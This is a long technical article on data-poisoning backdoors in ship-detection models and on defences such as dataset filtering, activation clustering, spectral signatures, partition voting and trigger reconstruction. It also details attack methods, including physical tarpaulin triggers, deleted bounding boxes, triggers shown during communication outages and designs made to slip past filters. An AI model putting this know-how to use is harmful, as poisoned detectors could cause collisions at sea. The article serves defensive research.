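A likely reason for the failures is that pasted triggers look too much alike. In an edited image, the pattern is usually flat, sharp and evenly lit, and it takes up a fixed share of the object's bounding box. A real sticker on a sign appears to tilt as the car passes, blurs with the motion and falls into shadow. A detector trained only on pasted triggers may learn to respond to such a narrow range of patterns that the real sticker doesn't activate the backdoor.

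This would also explain why some earlier attacks succeeded with real objects. Ma and colleagues trained their detector on photographs of the actual blue T-shirt, so the training data included its folds and shadows. The Plymouth team added its pattern digitally but varied its size, position and orientation, and the model responded to a flag at sea. The *BadNets* detector, trained with pasted triggers, also misread a sign with a real Post-it, but in a single photograph.

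The largest physical test with available figures suggests that real triggers can be reliable. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* tested attacks that make a detector miss an object, using 19 videos totaling about 11,800 frames and four detectors (YOLOv4 and the three from the T-shirt experiment). The videos varied in movement, distance, angle, lighting and how much the trigger was deformed. In most of them, the attack success rate was at or near 100%, and the poisoned detectors did as well as clean ones on ordinary images.

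Those figures cover two kinds of attacker, one who supplies data and a much more powerful one who trains the whole model for the customer. When the attacker could only poison data, two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN resisted better than the YOLO models, as in the T-shirt experiment. The test is also smaller than its 11,800 frames suggest. Frames from the same video share a place, a person and a camera, so the 19 videos are closer to 19 trials than to 11,800.

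Some newer attacks use triggers that would normally appear in the scene. Liao (2026) attacked lane-detection software using patches of mud and traffic cones as triggers. An image-generating model edits them into the picture, and extra terms in its loss keep the edited area consistent with its surroundings. Both triggers had relatively high success rates across the lighting conditions in CULane, a public set of road images. Because the test used edited images, it shows that the triggers tolerate changes in light within a dataset, but not that the attack works on a road.

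Cars encounter mud and traffic cones by chance, so a backdoor triggered by any muddy patch would also activate during ordinary testing, and the developer might find it.

Road results carry over to ships only in part. A car usually gets close to a sign, so the trigger appears large in its camera image within seconds. A ship's detector needs to recognise other vessels from much further away. With the camera described above, a boat 10 metres long spans about 33 pixels at 500 metres, and a 2-metre tarpaulin on its deck spans about seven. The detector might therefore detect the boat well before it can resolve the trigger.

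### From a wrong detection to an accident

If a boat is programmed to stop when it detects another vessel, the attack usually works only if the trigger is visible to the detector by the time the vessel is. For example, if Bauza's camera detected a boat at 500 metres while the software was in command, Bauza would stop and wait for its operator. A trigger that only became visible at 100 metres would come too late, unless the software then classified the way as clear and Bauza set off again.

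Many perception systems also use a tracker, a program that links boxes in successive frames when they seem to belong to the same object. A tracker can keep reporting an object for a while after the detector stops marking it. It can also ignore a box that appears in only one frame, which reduces false alarms. Walter and colleagues don't describe a tracker on Bauza. The success rates in the papers above count frames or objects, so they don't show how the same errors would have affected a tracker's output.

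A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a tracker reports an obstacle if at least three frames out of ten contain a box, and suppose for the moment that the detector's misses are independent from one frame to the next. If each frame has a probability $m$ of a miss, the chance that the tracker reports the boat within ten frames is

$$1 - m^{10} - 10(1-m)m^{9} - 45(1-m)^2m^{8}$$

The three subtracted terms are the chances of zero, one and two frames with a box. With $m = 0.86$, the average for YOLOv3 in the T-shirt experiment, the tracker reports the boat in about 15% of ten-frame periods. A minute of video at 25 frames per second contains 150 such periods, so the tracker would almost certainly report the boat at least once. With $m = 0.98$, the average after Ma and colleagues added more varied poison, the chance is below 0.1% per period and about 12% over the minute. Two attacks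 with high per-frame success rates could therefore have very different effects on a ship.

The weak assumption here is that misses are independent. If the detector misses a boat in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, because the two frames are almost identical. An average miss rate of 86% could mean that the detector finds the boat in every seventh frame, which would help the tracker, or that it loses the boat for the last 86% of its approach, which would not. Researchers could distinguish these cases by also reporting the longest run of consecutive misses and the distance at which that run began.

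An attack that changes an object's class is less likely to cause a collision than one that removes its box, because the tracker still has a box to follow. The true detection rate in *BadDet+* counts only boxes with the original class. Counting boxes of any class that makes the ship give way would be more useful for collision avoidance. By that measure, the attack in the pirate scenario failed in every frame.

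Other sensors may detect what the camera misses. Wolejsza, Koszelew and colleagues (2021) describe AVAL, a Polish project on autonomous navigation that combines radar, AIS and cameras mounted on a drone or on the ship's superstructure. They tested its image processing on board the ferry *Wolin*. Poisoned photographs would not affect the radar or the AIS receiver in such a system. This protection is weakest when the vessel to be detected is a small boat without AIS, especially if it is made of wood or rubber and returns only a faint radar echo. Walter and colleagues noted that Bauza's software had no second type of sensor as a backup, and they planned to test attacks on systems that combine cameras with radar, infrared and AIS.

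While the link to Bauza is up, the operator also sees the camera picture with the detector's boxes drawn over it and can notice a boat that has no box. How often operators would notice is unknown, and people who rely on the boxes may look less carefully at the water between them. Once the link fails, nobody is watching, so a backdoor can cause a collision on its own only if the trigger is in front of the camera during an outage. Walter and colleagues write that outages can be frequent and long, so an attacker might wait for one.

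They also sketch a larger attack, in which someone waits until an autonomous ship reaches a port entrance or a narrow channel and then displays the trigger on or near another vessel. To show what a blocked channel can cost, they cite the grounding of the container ship *Ever Given* in the Suez Canal, which they say disrupted about $54 billion of trade. That grounding did not involve a cyberattack. A large ship in such a channel would also normally have a crew on the bridge and a radar running, and the attack in the Plymouth trial did not have to overcome either.

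## Can the buyer find poisoned images before training?

The simplest check is to look at some of the images. Suppose the ship company draws $n$ images at random, a share $p$ of the delivery is poisoned, and the reviewer recognises a poisoned image with probability $d$. The chance that he recognises at least one is

$$1-(1-pd)^n$$

The probability that a given image is both poisoned and recognised is $pd$, and the formula subtracts from 1 the probability that this is true of none of the $n$ images. In the example, $p$ is 0.5%, so a sample of 500 images has about a 92% chance of including at least one poisoned image, but the chance of recognising one can be far lower because it also depends on $d$.

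| Share of poisoned images the reviewer recognises | Chance of catching at least one in 500 | Images needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92% | about 600 |
| One in ten | 22% | about 6,000 |
| One in a hundred | 2.5% | more than the whole delivery |

For a good clean-label attack, $d$ is close to zero, and a larger sample barely helps.

The formula also assumes that each poisoned image gives the reviewer an independent chance to detect the attack. Suppose instead that one reviewer in ten knows to look for boats without boxes and the other nine miss every one. The average $d$ is still 0.1, but the chance of catching the attack falls to a tenth of 92%, or about 9%.

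Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured how well professional labellers find poisoned images. They made 16 sets of 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a public collection with ten classes, and poisoned 10% of the pictures in each, using a different attack for each set. They recruited 48 labellers from three annotation companies. Each labeller saw every picture in one set with its label and marked those that looked tampered with or wrongly labelled.

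| What the attacker altered | Attacks tested | Poisoned images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8% |
| Image and label | 10 | 11% |
| Image only | 5 | over 86% |

Marking a tenth of the pictures at random would miss 90% of the poisoned ones, so the professionals did little better than chance when the labels were correct. They also marked 9% of the clean pictures. At that rate, a reviewer of 500 bought images would raise about 45 false alarms alongside two or three poisoned images. The test was also easier than checking a harbour scene, where a reviewer might have to notice that one boat out of fifteen lacks a box. Each CIFAR-10 picture has one label and no boxes.

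### Checking the labels

Software can check all 20,000 images, for example by comparing each image's label with the labels of similar images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a version of this check designed to stop feature collisions, the clean-label attack of Shafahi and colleagues. A network computes the features of every training image, and the program finds the few images whose features are closest to those of the image it is checking. If most of these neighbours have a different label, the program discards the image. This catches the crafted picture of a fishing boat because its features lie among those of patrol boats, so its neighbours are labelled "patrol boat".

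The check assumes that most of an image's neighbours are correctly labelled. A supplier can break this assumption by delivering many similar poisoned images with the same false label, which then become each other's neighbours. The check may also fail if the company computes features with a different network from the attacker's, because the poisoned image's features may no longer be close to those it was crafted to match.

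The ship company could run a similar check by training its own detector on its 80,000 photographs alone, running it on the bought images, and listing every boat that the detector marks with confidence but the supplier's annotation leaves out. That detector has never seen the supplier's data, so it cannot have learned from that data to ignore boats with tarpaulins. The check relies on the same observation as *META-SIFT*, that a model trained on the clean part of a dataset has a high loss on the poisoned part. Zeng and colleagues tested *META-SIFT* on classifiers, so how well the approach would work on missing boxes is unknown.

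Comparing the supplier's boxes with the detector's is probably the best check against the tarpaulin attack, but it would also flag every accidental annotation error. It would work less well on kinds of vessel missing from the company's own photographs, which the company bought the images to cover. It would miss a clean-label attack, because the two sets of boxes would agree.

Other filters train a model on the suspect data and track the loss on each example. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, poisoned examples often reach a low loss early in training, presumably because a fixed trigger is easier to learn than a varied object. This pattern doesn't hold for flipped labels without a trigger, because nothing in the picture makes the false label easy to learn. When Zeng and colleagues used early loss to choose clean-looking images from a set with flipped labels,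 69% of the chosen images were clean, compared with the 83% expected from choosing at random.

### Clusters of activations

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) examines the network's activations, the numbers that its internal units produce. A network may classify both a poisoned stop sign and a clean speed-limit sign as "speed limit", but for different reasons. It responds to the numerals on the speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a sticker in the poisoned image, so its activations should differ between the two.

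The method first trains a network on the suspect data, then runs all the training images through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. For each label, it reduces the activations to ten numbers per image and uses k-means to divide the images into two groups.

K-means always produces two groups, even in clean data, so the program must then check whether one of them is poisoned. In the tests, clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, whereas a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. A slower but more reliable test is to leave out one group, train a new network on the rest, and use it to classify the omitted images. If it classifies most of them as stop signs although they are labeled "speed limit", they are probably poisoned.

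This method found every poisoned image in the traffic-sign tests and nearly every one in the handwritten-digit tests. But poisoned images made up at least 10% of each affected class, and 10% was too little for the researchers to plant a working backdoor in the sign classifier. They had also cropped each sign from its video frame beforehand.

The method assumes that the most obvious division within a class is between poisoned and clean images. If 100 mislabelled tarpaulin boats make up a fraction of a percent of their assigned class, k-means is more likely to separate large boats from small ones, or day from dusk. The method also works less well when the trigger is subtle. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports that the groups do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

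False alarms are another problem. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied the method to backdoor-like patterns that models had learned from ordinary data. It scored sets of clean images and sets that also included triggered ones by how clearly each set's images separated into two groups. The scores overlapped, and many of the clean sets scored highest.

*RPP* (2026) found that when some classes have far more images than others, backdoors need less poisoned data, and existing filters find less of it and raise more false alarms. Class sizes are very unequal in ship data, as the class counts of the Singapore dataset show.

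### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each image an outlier score instead of dividing a class in two. They too first train a network on the suspect data. For each class they compute the average feature list $m$ and the direction $v$ along which the features vary most. An image with features $h$ is suspicious if

$$|\langle h-m,\,v\rangle|$$

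is large, which means that it lies far from the average along that direction. They remove the images with the highest scores and train again. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which still uses the method as a first filter, explains why it can work: the trigger is a feature that all the poisoned images share, so it pulls them the same way.

This works only if the trigger causes the largest variation in the class. If poisoned images make up a share $q$ of the class and their average features lie at a distance $D$ from those of the clean images, they add $q(1-q)D^2$ to the variance in that direction. To match the natural variation, $D$ must be about 3.3 times the largest natural standard deviation if $q$ is 10%, and about 32 times that standard deviation if $q$ is 0.1%. A refinement called SPECTRE reduces this problem by rescaling the features so that natural variation counts equally in every direction.

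An attacker can also keep the distance between poisoned and clean images small. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed that the two groups separate under a range of earlier attacks, then designed attacks in which they barely separate. They included some images that carry the trigger but keep their correct label, which weakens the link between the trigger and the false answer. The tarpaulin supplier could do this by drawing correct boxes around some of the boats with tarpaulins. Qi, Xie and colleagues also varied the trigger between images and made it weaker in training than in use.

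How well clustering and spectral filters work also depends on how the company trains its network. Many developers start from a public network and adjust only part of it. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested several filters in that situation, with 20% of the target class poisoned, and found that the features that usually distinguish poisoned images from clean ones became indistinct. A company could avoid this by training a whole network just for the inspection and then discarding it, though that takes time and computing power.

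### AutoDetect

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO built a filter that needs neither labels nor a model trained on the suspect data. They wanted a quick check for military object detectors.

AutoDetect uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The researchers trained it on the everyday photographs in COCO, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and should do worse on an artificial patch. AutoDetect shrinks each image to 320 by 320 pixels, rebuilds it, and measures the error at every pixel. It then slides a window of 25 by 25 pixels across the image and averages the error inside the window at each position. It flags the image if the largest average is unusually high compared with the errors on a small set of clean images.

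The team tested AutoDetect on three sets of photographs and made a copy of every image with a colourful patch at a random spot. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AutoDetect reached 0.965 on COCO, 0.970 on Pascal VOC and 0.941 on 1,456 pictures of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars that the team gathered.

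Patches smaller than the window were much harder to find, as these results on COCO show:

| Patch width | AUROC, 25-pixel window | AUROC, window as wide as the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.503 | 0.632 |
| 15 pixels | 0.527 | 0.831 |
| 20 pixels | 0.802 | 0.913 |
| 25 pixels | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| 40 pixels | 0.951 | 0.986 |

A 10-pixel patch covers 16% of the 25-pixel window, so the accurately reconstructed pixels around it lower the average error. The buyer can choose a smaller window but does not know the trigger's size. The patch's appearance also affects how easy it is to find. A chessboard was the easiest, and a picture of a banana with a white border was harder to find than the other patches on all three datasets.

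A tarpaulin on a distant boat might be 20 pixels wide in a frame 1,920 pixels wide. Shrinking the frame to 320 pixels would reduce the tarpaulin to about three. The company could instead cut each frame into about 24 tiles at full resolution, but each extra tile adds another chance of a false alarm. A chequered tarpaulin has the strong contrast that AutoDetect picks up best, but so do flags and painted hull numbers.

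Liezenga and colleagues inserted all their patches digitally and say it is unclear whether AutoDetect would find physical ones. AutoDetect assumes that poison looks artificial, so it may miss a physical patch such as a tarpaulin on a boat. It cannot detect an annotator's deletion of bounding boxes, because that changes no pixels.

The study also did not test whether removing the flagged images prevents a backdoor. Its attack, a version of the one by Chan and colleagues that misnames every object, worked poorly on the military images. With 30% of the images poisoned, it succeeded at most 39% of the time, and the models often misclassified images without the patch at a similar rate. The false labels may therefore have caused more of the errors than the patch did.

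### SCR

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares suspect images with a small trusted set. Earlier filters often mistake unusual clean images for poisoned ones because both are far from the class average, so SCR builds a separate point of comparison for each image.

The researchers first train a classifier on the suspect data and use it to compute features. They also need about 30 clean reference images for each class. For an image with features $h$, the program looks for the mixture of reference features $r_j$ from the same class that comes closest, by choosing weights $a_j$ to minimise

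$$\Big\|h-\sum_j a_j r_j\Big\|^2+k\sum_j a_j^2$$

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The constant $k$ discourages putting all the weight on a single reference. The program subtracts the best mixture from $h$, leaving a residual, which is the part of the image that the clean references cannot account for.

A large residual may only mean that the references include nothing similar. SCR therefore checks whether many images in a class have residuals that point the same way, as they would if they all contained the same trigger. It examines a class further only if this shared shift is much stronger than in the other classes. Within such a class, it flags the images that lie furthest along the shared direction, using a cut-off calculated from the clean references.

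Yang and colleagues tested SCR against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have more classes. On average, SCR found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images in each collection and wrongly flagged less than 2% of the clean ones. It flagged nothing in the original, unpoisoned collections. After they removed the flagged images and retrained, the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average.

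All eight filters compared with SCR failed on at least one attack in each collection. The researchers gave SPECTRE an unfair advantage by supplying the target class and the number of poisoned images, but it still found only about two-thirds of those images on average in the two larger collections. On CIFAR-100, SPECTRE found 17% of the images poisoned by an attack of the kind Qi and colleagues designed, while SCR found 99.8%.

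Without the step that compares classes, SCR wrongly flagged between 47% and 63% of clean images. This step assumes that the attacker has chosen one target class, and Yang and colleagues leave attacks on several classes to future work. If a supplier spread false labels over most of the classes, no class would stand out.

The poison in these tests was also more concentrated than the ship company would face. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so if an attacker poisons 1% of the collection, poisoned images make up about a tenth of the target class. The other collections have smaller classes, and the poisoned share of the target class was at least as high. Yang and colleagues' results therefore do not show whether SCR could find 100 poisoned images in a class of many thousands.

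### Many objects in one image

Most of these methods, including SCR, assume one label per image, but a harbour photograph might have fifteen boxes in four classes. Its features describe the whole scene, so a tarpaulin on one boat changes them very little.

The company could cut out every annotated box and treat each one as a separate image, as Chen, Carvalho and colleagues did with traffic signs. It could then use clustering or SCR to look for tarpaulin boats that the supplier had labelled as buoys. But if the supplier left out the box, there is nothing to cut out, because the boat is part of the unlabelled background, along with quays, waves and everything else that nobody annotated. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) gives vanishing and invented objects as reasons why existing defences are "fundamentally inadequate" for detectors.

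The program could partly fix this by also cutting out the boxes proposed by the detector trained on the company's own photographs. It could then group the proposed boxes that match no annotation and check whether many of them share an unusual feature. This approach combines methods that researchers have tested separately on classifiers. It would still miss any boat that the company's detector fails to find.

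The anomaly detectors that factories use to find scratches and other product defects do not solve the problem either. Liezenga and colleagues tried four of them on images with patches, and three did no better than guessing on COCO. One of the three, PatchCore, stores features from normal images and measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest stored ones. This works when every picture shows the same kind of part on the same background. Street scenes, like harbours, vary too much for a limited set of stored examples to cover.

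### What a filter flags in a mostly clean delivery

Walter and colleagues at Plymouth, whose poisoned detector failed to react to a vessel with a flag, also trained a neural network to filter out poisoned ship images. When tested on images it had not seen, the filter found 71% of the poisoned ones (its recall), and 88% of the images it flagged were poisoned (its precision).

Precision depends on how much poison the test set contains, and Walter and colleagues do not report that share. If it was $s$, then for recall $R$ and precision $P$ the share of clean images that the filter wrongly flags is

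$$R\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

With a half-poisoned test set, this comes to about 9.7%. The ship company's delivery contains 100 poisoned images and 19,900 clean ones. The filter would flag about 71 of the first and 1,930 of the second, so fewer than one flagged image in 25 would be poisoned. The result looks better if the test set had less poison in it:

| Assumed share of poison in the test set | Clean images wrongly flagged | Poisoned images found | Precision on the delivery |
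|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1,930 | 71 | 4% |
| 30% | about 830 | 71 | 8% |
| 10% | about 210 | 71 | 25% |

The same caution applies to AutoDetect, since half the images in its tests had a patch. On Pascal VOC it classified 95% of images correctly. If its error rate were the same on poisoned and clean images, it would find 95 of the supplier's 100 poisoned images and wrongly flag about 1,000 clean ones, so only about 9% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

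Reviewing 2,000 flagged images can still be worthwhile. A random sample of that size would contain about ten poisoned images, and the set flagged by the Plymouth filter would contain about seven times as many. At a minute per image, one person could review the set in about 33 hours, which is a small effort compared with the harm a collision could cause. Walter and colleagues suggest using the filter this way, to select images for closer inspection.

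The reviewer would mainly need to spot what the images have in common. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues display each suspicious group as a mosaic of small pictures, and one of their mosaics clearly shows that the "speed limits" are stop signs with a sticker. In a mosaic of unboxed boats, 71 chequered tarpaulins would be much easier to notice than the ten or so in a random sample of the same size. The company could then search the rest of the delivery for the tarpaulin and find most of the remaining 29 images.

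Deleting all the flagged images without looking at them is less attractive. The company would lose a tenth of what it bought, probably including many of the unusual vessels it needed most. The 29 unflagged poisoned images would stay, and nobody knows whether that is enough for a backdoor. Even with SCR's accurate filtering, accuracy on clean images of the target class was two to four points lower than when Yang and colleagues removed only the true poison.

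All of this assumes that the Plymouth filter would detect the tarpaulin as well as it detected the poison in its own test. That is optimistic, because Plymouth's poisoned images carried an added coloured pattern, and a network trained on them may not detect an ordinary object on deck. If recall fell to 10%, the roughly 2,000 flagged images would contain about ten poisoned ones, no more than a random sample of the same size.

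### Where to find clean images

AutoDetect and SCR both need a small number of images that the company knows to be clean. Liezenga and colleagues used 99 for their military pictures, and SCR would need 360 for a dataset with twelve classes. Zeng and colleagues tested a filter that found 99.95% of poisoned images when it had 100 clean references, but only 3.11% after they replaced one reference with a poisoned image.

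Drawing the reference images from the delivery is therefore risky. If 0.5% of the delivered images are poisoned, a random set of 99 has a 39% chance of including at least one poisoned image, and a set of 360 has an 83% chance.

Liezenga and colleagues point out that checking 99 images by hand is much quicker than checking a whole dataset. The professional labellers in the test missed 11% of poisoned images with false labels and 86% of clean-label ones. If reviewers miss the same shares, hand-checking cuts the chance that a poisoned image remains among the 99 from 39% to about 5% for false labels, but only to about 35% for clean-label poison.

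The company's own photographs are a better source, provided that its staff redraw the boxes and the files come from storage that outsiders could not reach. A small firm could annotate 360 images in a few days. But if the company bought pictures of Asian fishing harbours because all its own come from the North Sea, its references will not resemble the clean images it bought. SCR could then flag an ordinary difference between harbours as a trigger. The company would need at least a few trusted images from the new waters, which might mean sending someone with a camera or asking a customer whose vessel already operates there.

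A second supplier could provide the references if it has no connection to the first, but many maritime collections reuse the same older datasets, and one owner can trade under two names. Checking who a supplier is requires a different kind of inspection.

*META-SIFT* presents a program for extracting clean images from an untrusted dataset. The program searches for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. Testing every split would take too long, so a small second network gives each image a weight between zero and one, and the program adjusts that network step by step. It repeats this several times with slightly altered images, combines the weights, and keeps the highest-weighted images in each class. Zeng and colleagues report that the selected images were all clean under a wide range of attacks.

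Liezenga and colleagues suggest using it to supply AutoDetect's references. The method depends on poisoned images being a minority and differing from the clean ones. Zeng and colleagues tested it on classifiers with one label per image. For a ship detector, the method would also have to treat a missing box as a sign of possible poisoning, but honest annotators leave out boxes too.

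## Can training and testing catch or contain what inspection misses?

Some poisoned images will get past inspection, most likely those whose labels are correct. During training, the ship company can limit how much any one image affects the detector. It can then search the finished detector for a backdoor, and on board it can avoid relying on a single camera and a single model.

### Partition voting

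In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divided a training set into slices with no images in common, trained a separate classifier on each slice, and took the class with the most votes. A hash function, a fixed calculation on an image's contents, assigned each image to a slice. Adding an image doesn't move any of the others, so it changes only one classifier and at most one vote.

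Suppose the ship company trains 50 classifiers this way, and 40 of them call a vessel a ferry while 10 call it a buoy. Each corrupted classifier that switches from "ferry" to "buoy" narrows the gap by two. After 14 switches "ferry" still leads by 26 to 24, and after 15 the vote is tied. In general, if the leading class has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$, the result withstands

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{a-b-e}{2}\right\rfloor$$

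added images. Here $e$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down, so $r$ is 14 or 15. The guarantee holds whatever the images show, so it covers clean-label attacks too. Altering an image that is already in the set counts as two changes, because the altered version may belong in a different slice.

The supplier in the example adds 100 poisoned images. If the hash function scatters them at random, they reach about 43 of the 50 slices, and the guarantee no longer applies. A supplier who could predict the hash could reach all 50. Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, which an attacker might adjust to control where an image goes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) instead uses a weighted sum with randomly drawn weights. If the company keeps such weights secret, the supplier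 cannot choose which slices his images reach.

The guarantee assumes that one poisoned image is enough to corrupt a classifier, which is usually too pessimistic. Wang and Feizi tested poisoning beyond what the guarantee covers, using 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. They pasted a black square covering a sixteenth of the picture onto some photographs and gave those images a false label.

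| Poisoned images | Attack success, one model | Attack success, 16 slices |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70% | 23% |
| 64 | 85% | 57% |
| 128 | 95% | 84% |
| 384 | 98% | 97% |

With 32 poisoned images split among 16 slices, each slice holds two on average, as would each of the ship company's 50 slices. Voting helped a good deal at that level, but made little difference once each slice held eight or more poisoned images. It worked much better when the trigger was a single black pixel. With 3,843 poisoned images, that attack succeeded 81% of the time against a single model and 2% of the time against a vote among models trained on the 16 slices.

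Wang and Feizi attribute the benefit to an effect they call poisoning overfitting, in which an attack weakens when the training set shrinks, even if the share of poison stays the same. So for these classifiers, the number of poisoned images mattered as well as their share. The single-model results are worrying for the ship company because the 128 poisoned images were only 0.01% of the training set, a tenth of the supplier's rate. However, the trigger was a large black square, which is easy to learn.

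### What the vote costs

Each classifier learns from a small part of the data and is less accurate as a result. Levine and Feizi tested the method on 39,209 pictures of German traffic signs and on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10:

| Data | Slices | Accuracy of one slice's classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Added or deleted images that half the test pictures withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
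| Traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

More slices allow a larger guarantee in principle, but here they reduced it because weak classifiers rarely agree by a wide margin. In the harder test by Wang and Feizi, accuracy fell from 53% with one model to 18% with 16 slices. They suggest estimating how many slices are workable by dividing the dataset's size by the number of images an accurate enough model needs. If a ship detector needs 20,000 images, the company's 100,000 allow five slices, and even a unanimous vote of five withstands only two poisoned images.

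Training a network on each slice doesn't have to take longer than training one large network. Wang and Feizi used narrower networks for the slices, and training all 16 took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large one. But once deployed, all 16 have to process every picture, which took up to eight times as long. Later schemes get larger guarantees from the same data. *Run-Off Election* (2023), for example, does so by replacing the simple majority vote.

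Levine and Feizi got much better results against an attacker who changes only labels, like the dishonest annotator working on the company's own photographs. Because the pictures are unaltered, every classifier can learn general visual features from all of them without their labels, and use only the labels in its own slice. With 400 slices, the vote classified 96% of traffic signs correctly, and its results for half of the test pictures withstood 176 changed labels.

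Researchers disagree about whether these guarantees cover backdoors. According to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), partition methods cannot be used to reason about backdoors. Wang and Feizi think the guarantees apply, provided the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. The two sides may mean different things by a guarantee. The formula is valid for any picture, including one of a boat with a tarpaulin, but the company cannot count the votes on a picture it does not have. It would have to count them once the system photographs such a boat at sea, where a narrow vote could serve as a warning.

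All these tests used classifiers. Fifty detectors would produce fifty sets of boxes, and software would first have to match the boxes that refer to the same boat. Rare vessels are also a problem, because 400 pictures of kayaks would give each slice only eight.

### Slicing by supplier

The company could instead keep each supplier's images together. With 50 slices of 2,000 images, the 20,000 bought images fill ten slices and the company's own photographs fill forty. The supplier can then corrupt at most ten votes, however many images he poisons. If the vote would otherwise be 40 to 10, switching ten votes from the majority would still leave it at 30 to 20.

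Two research groups have tested the same idea where several parties train a model together, though applying it to bought ship images is an inference. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assigns each contributor to one group by a hash of its user ID, trains a model per group, and combines the models' predictions by vote. The contributors might be phones or companies that keep their data to themselves. The guarantee holds up to a certain number of malicious contributors, rather than a certain number of poisoned images. In a test with 1,000 contributors, 100 of them malicious, split into 500 groups, the vote was certain to classify at least 81% of handwritten digits correctly, whatever the attackers did.

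In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) used a separate model for each of 20 data owners. When they pooled the data instead, an attacker who controlled a single owner could plant a backdoor that worked every time. With separate models, they could discard any that scored badly on validation data and let the rest vote, which greatly reduced the attack's success. They tested this with the attacker controlling up to nine owners.

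An attacker can defeat such a voting scheme by posing as several contributors. Cao and colleagues mention that one powerful computer could simulate many fake phones. Setting up several image vendors is more work, but a government could do it. The vote would then protect the company only if it found out who owned the vendors.

The scheme also has a drawback that the random slices do not. If only the supplier's ten models have learned to recognise the vessels missing from the company's own photographs, such as Asian fishing boats, the other forty will outvote them, and the company will have gained nothing from buying the data.

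It would be better for the software to report a vessel whenever at least five of the 50 detectors mark it. The ten detectors trained on the supplier's images could then pick out the new fishing boats. A tarpaulin could not hide a vessel that the company's own photographs cover, because the other forty detectors never trained on the supplier's images, but it could still hide one of the new fishing boats. A supplier could also make the ship stop for a vessel that isn't there, but that usually does less harm than a collision.

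*A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proposes another way to use data the developer trusts, which is to select at random only from the data that might be poisoned. The ship company could give all 80,000 of its own photographs to each of 50 detectors and divide the bought images among them, 400 to each. Each detector would lose little accuracy and train on about two poisoned images. But the company would have to process about 40 times as many images in each pass over the data.

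A small firm might prefer to train two detectors, one on all the data and one on only its own photographs. Two models cannot form a majority, but if only the second marks a boat, that is a reason to slow the ship. This works only if the detectors share no source of poison. If both start from the same downloaded weights, a backdoor in those weights could make both fail, and the same applies to all 50 models in a partition vote.

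### Choosing a detector

The choice of detector may matter more than any special training method. *BadDet+* reports how well attackers could make detectors miss traffic signs by adding a blue square to the training images and deleting the sign's bounding box. The table shows the share of triggered signs that each detector missed, first with squares pasted into images and then with real squares on physical signs.

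| Detector | mAP without a backdoor | Missed, pasted trigger | Missed, real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 55.3 | 4% | 0.5% |
| FCOS | 58.5 | 59% | 15% |
| YOLOv5 | 60.9 | 65% | 36% |
| DINO | 59.3 | 94% | 70% |

FCOS works in a single pass, like the YOLO models, while DINO uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Faster R-CNN's strong result fits the T-shirt experiment, in which it also resisted a vanishing attack. But on COCO's everyday photographs, the same kind of attack made it miss 40% of triggered objects.

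Faster R-CNN was also less vulnerable to attacks that change an object's class than the attack's success rate suggests. It reported the attacker's class for 96% of triggered signs, but it also reported the correct class for 86%. A ship that avoids anything marked as a vessel would be safe in those cases. Choosing Faster R-CNN lowers ordinary accuracy by a few points, which matters because missing a boat is dangerous even without an attack.

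### Reconstructing the trigger

Once the detector is trained, the company can look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Trigger reconstruction, which researchers usually call trigger inversion, searches for a small pattern that makes the model fail when pasted onto clean images. For a classifier, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Django*, write the search as

$$\min_{m,p}\ \sum_x L\big(f((1-m)x+mp),\,t\big)+b\,|m|$$

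The clean images are $x$ and the pattern is $p$. The mask $m$ gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 that sets how much the pattern covers the image there. The first term is small when the model $f$ gives the wrong answer $t$. The second term grows with the size of the mask, which steers the search towards small patterns, and $b$ sets the strength of this effect.

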